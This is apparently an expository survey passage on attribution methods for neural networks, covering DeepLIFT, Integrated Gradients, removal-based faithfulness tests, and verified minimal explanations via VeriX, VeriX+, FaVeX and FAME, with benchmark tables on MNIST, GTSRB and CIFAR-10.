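DeepLIFT and the relaxation with parallel lines can give the same scores on N. If the reference is the corner x = 4, y = −5 of box B and the input is x = 6, y = 1, both neurons go from their lower bound to their upper bound, and both methods give scores of 0.98 and 7.02. The scores add up to 8, the difference in output between the two corners. Integrated Gradients also gives these scores. With a single hidden layer, the value entering each neuron changes at a constant rate along the line from the reference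 to the input, so the neuron's average slope equals the finite difference.

In deeper networks, DeepLIFT can depend on how the network computes its function. Two networks that compute

ReLU(x − 1 − ReLU(y))

and

ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(y))

have the same output for every input. For x = 3, y = 1 and a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradient of the function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence a basic flaw, since training could arrive at either version by chance. Relaxation coefficients have the same dependence.

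Three small functions show what the average slopes still miss. The third is min(x_1, x_2), which a network can compute as x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2). For each function, the box spans the region between the reference and the input.

| | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2 | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), from −1 to 1 | min, from (0, 0) to (1, 3): x_1 | min: x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
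| Size of gradient at the input times distance | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallel-line coefficient times width | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All the average slopes correct the saturation error, and all give 0 for the second function, |x|, as the relaxation coefficient did. For the minimum, x_1 is the smaller input along the whole line, so both attribution methods attribute the output entirely to x_1. The chord covers the whole box, including the part where x_2 is smaller, and its coefficients rank the inputs equally.

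Whether x_2 should get credit depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs, give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between this equal split and giving all the credit to one input somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the latter misleading. They add a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to Shapley values.

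### Testing a ranking by removing inputs

A common test of an attribution is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the prediction falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this drop comprehensiveness. It also describes sufficiency, the drop when only those inputs remain. It notes that these and other common measures of faithfulness are not equivalent.

Removing the top-ranked input and keeping only that input are tests that can contradict each other, even in the saturated example with two inputs. If a method ranks x_1 first, removing x_1 does not change the output, which suggests that x_1 is irrelevant. Keeping only x_1 does not change the output either, which suggests that x_1 is sufficient on its own.

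Another measure checks whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(x'). Methods with the completeness property pass automatically, so passing gives little evidence of whether they divide the total correctly. For the minimum of two inputs, scores of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1/2 and 1/2 would all pass.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares results of removal tests from studies on satellite images and simulated climate data. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures the change in output, generally scored high, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input often scored low. Occlusion has an advantage in these tests because it measures almost the same thing they do. A gradient with a low score may still be accurate for small changes, since removing a pixel is usually a large change and a local slope may be a poor guide to its effect.

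The main objection to these tests is that removal creates unnatural inputs. An image with hundreds of blacked-out pixels resembles nothing in the training data, and the network's prediction score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and could not think of a test that separated the attribution method's errors from those of the network or the perturbation. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests often cannot reliably distinguish genuine attribution maps from random ones. Its metric excludes changes that make the network predict an unrelated label. In a user study, this metric's rankings matched people's preferences much better than those of existing tests, although people may prefer a map that looks sensible over one that reflects what the network does.

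To deal with the distribution shift that removing pixels causes, ROAR ("remove and retrain") retrains the network on images with those pixels removed. But the test then measures a different network. If two inputs carry the same information and one is removed, the retrained network can use the other and stay accurate, even if the original network relied on the one removed.

A high score can also be misleading. An insertion test adds pixels in the ranked order and records how the output for the target label changes. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), an optimization method called EQO had the best insertion scores on every architecture, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. It could also produce the target label from an all-black input. The paper attributes this to rerouting, in which the chosen pixels control the output through internal features different from those behind the original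 prediction. A filter that discourages changes to the network's intermediate values restored coherent maps.

### Sets of inputs that provably fix the prediction

Formal explanation methods use a verifier instead of removal tests. They look for a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee the prediction, rather than a score for every input. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) defines a robust explanation as a set of inputs such that, if their values are fixed, changing each of the other inputs by up to ε cannot change the prediction. In verification terms, the inputs in the explanation have intervals of width 0 and the others have intervals of width 2ε.

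All the inputs together trivially form an explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. VeriX goes through the inputs one by one, starting with an empty set of irrelevant inputs. At each step, it lets the current input vary along with every input already in that set. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, VeriX adds the current input to the set. Otherwise, it keeps the input's value fixed and adds the input to the explanation.

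If the verifier always reaches an answer, the explanation is minimal, meaning that freeing any one more input would break the guarantee. It need not be the smallest possible explanation, because the result depends on the order in which VeriX checks the inputs. For the saturated function at x_1 = x_2 = 1, with ε = 1 and the output required to stay above 0.5, the first input checked is free to vary because the other keeps the output at 1. The second input must then stay fixed, so it alone forms the explanation. VeriX therefore detects the influence that the gradient missed, but an input outside the explanation may still be important.

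A score that estimates influence is useful here for choosing the order. As in branch and bound, a bad score cannot make the result false, but it can make the explanation larger, which gives a person more to read.

### Deletion order and bound order

VeriX changes one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence in its prediction falls, and checks the least sensitive pixels first. For GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, it sets the pixel to 0. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reverses the pixel's brightness, because most of the background is already 0.

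Wu, Wu and Barrett compared this order with a random one, using both a complete verifier and DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds. The table gives the average number of pixels in the explanation, out of 784 for MNIST images and 1,024 for GTSRB images.

| | MNIST, random order | MNIST, sensitivity order | GTSRB, random order | GTSRB, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 467 | 331 | 400 | 385 |
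| Complete verifier | 294 | 181 | 384 | 357 |

With the complete verifier, the sensitivity order made explanations 39% smaller on MNIST and 7% smaller on GTSRB. It increased the time per MNIST image from 157 to 175 seconds. On MNIST, a better verifier helped more than the sensitivity order, since the complete verifier produced smaller explanations with a random order than DeepPoly did with the sensitivity order. On GTSRB, bound propagation was often enough because the allowed changes were only 0.5% of the brightness range, compared with 5% on MNIST.

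The explanations for MNIST digits often include black background pixels. For a handwritten 2, certain pixels have to stay black because turning them white could make the digit a 0 or a 3. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give all of these pixels a score of 0.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in the sensitivity order. Deleting a pixel can change its value by far more than ε, so the sensitivity score may reflect a change that the explanation does not allow. The paper's program, VeriX+, instead lets each pixel vary by ε while the others stay fixed. It uses interval arithmetic or CROWN to compute a lower bound on the predicted label's score, and it checks the pixels with the highest bounds first.

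VeriX+ also saves time by checking pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch is irrelevant, the program moves on; otherwise it splits the batch in half. This gives the same explanation as checking the pixels one by one in the same order. Both orders in the next table use batches, so the comparison shows the effect of the order alone. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of objects and animals.

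| Network | Pixels, deletion or reversal order | Pixels, bound order | Time, deletion or reversal order | Time, bound order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 180 | 30 s | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 101 | 46 s | 42 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 | 334 | 234 s | 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 | 356 | 394 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 466 | 292 s | 239 s |
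| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 554 | 448 s | 371 s |

The bound order made the GTSRB explanations 37% smaller and cut the time by 36%. A better order puts more irrelevant pixels next to each other, so larger batches pass in a single check. The gain on MNIST was small, perhaps because the earlier explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

The size of an explanation is also related to whether the prediction is correct. On the fully connected MNIST network, VeriX+ needed an average of 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Adversarial training reduced these averages to 128 and 311.

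### Tighter bounds and better orders

VeriX+ ranks pixels by the predicted label's score, but the prediction changes only when another label's score exceeds it. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore rank pixels by a lower bound on the difference between the predicted label's score and the highest score among the other labels. Their program, FaVeX, can compute this bound with interval arithmetic or with α-CROWN, which optimizes the lower slopes of the relaxation. They ran the same search with four pixel orders on small fully connected networks. The table gives the average number of pixels for the networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

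| Order | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94 | 852 | 311 |
| VeriX+ | 77 | 290 | 223 |
| FaVeX, interval arithmetic | 83 | 287 | 221 |
| FaVeX, α-CROWN | 102 | 287 | 204 |

On GTSRB, the three orders based on bounds produced much smaller explanations than VeriX's order, but differed little from each other. On MNIST, α-CROWN gave the worst order, even though its bounds are tighter than those from interval arithmetic. This may be because each score is computed by varying one pixel alone, while the size of the explanation depends on how many pixels can vary together. A score that is accurate for single pixels therefore need not give a good order.

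FaVeX also reuses work from one check to the next, which makes it up to 16 times faster on these networks than a batch search like VeriX+'s. Larger networks are still difficult. On an MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs, a standard explanation took about four hours and contained 452 pixels. The verifier timed out on all of them, so it was unclear which ones mattered. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose letting such unsettled pixels keep varying during later checks. Explanations then took 74 minutes and contained about 457 pixels, and the program found an actual change of prediction for 207 of them. These averages cover only three images.

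### Freeing many inputs with one linear bound

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAME* that choosing a good order already requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method instead frees many pixels at once. It can't free every pixel that passes an individual check, because freeing two pixels together may change the prediction even if freeing either one alone doesn't.

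FAME uses CROWN to compute, for each rival label k, a linear upper bound on how far k's score exceeds the predicted label's. At the original image, this bound is negative if the relaxation is tight enough. Let m_k be its distance below zero, and let a_kj be its coefficient for pixel j. If the pixel can move by ε in either direction, it can raise the bound by at most |a_kj| ε. A set of pixels is therefore safe to free if, for every rival label k,

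sum over the freed pixels of |a_kj| ε ≤ m_k

Each term is half the relaxation score |a_i| w_i, because the width w_i is 2ε. Branch and bound uses that score only to guide the choice of which input to split, but here the sum of the terms is part of a proof, because the linear bound holds everywhere in the region and the sum covers all the freed pixels together.

FAME then tries to free as many pixels as the margins allow. In an example from the paper, the margins for two rival labels are 10 and 20, and three pixels could raise the two bounds by these amounts:

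| Pixel | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Largest share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program picks the pixel with the smallest share first, so it frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1. Their totals are 5 and 11. Adding pixel 2 would raise the first total to 12, above the margin of 10, so pixel 2 stays fixed for now.

Linear bounds are loose when every pixel can vary. FAME therefore computes them for a smaller region in which at most m pixels vary at once, which is enough to justify freeing up to m pixels. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds and repeats. When it can't free another batch this way, it tests the remaining pixels with CROWN. The table compares the result with VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier.

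| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller explanations on three. Its explanations can be smaller despite its weaker verifier because a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. They may still contain pixels that only an exact verifier could free. Running VeriX+ on them reduced the average explanation for the convolutional MNIST network to 114 pixels, and the two steps together took 34 seconds.

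Recomputing the bounds matters most in deeper networks. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory, one pass freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated passes freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure should free at least as many pixels as repeated passes, but Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 for it, so the two averages may cover different sets of images.

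*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) shrinks the network to make each verifier check faster. Finding a minimal explanation takes a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs, and each check is an NP-complete problem. The method merges neurons that behave similarly over the region and computes a set of outputs guaranteed to contain the original network's output. An explanation that the verifier proves on the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.
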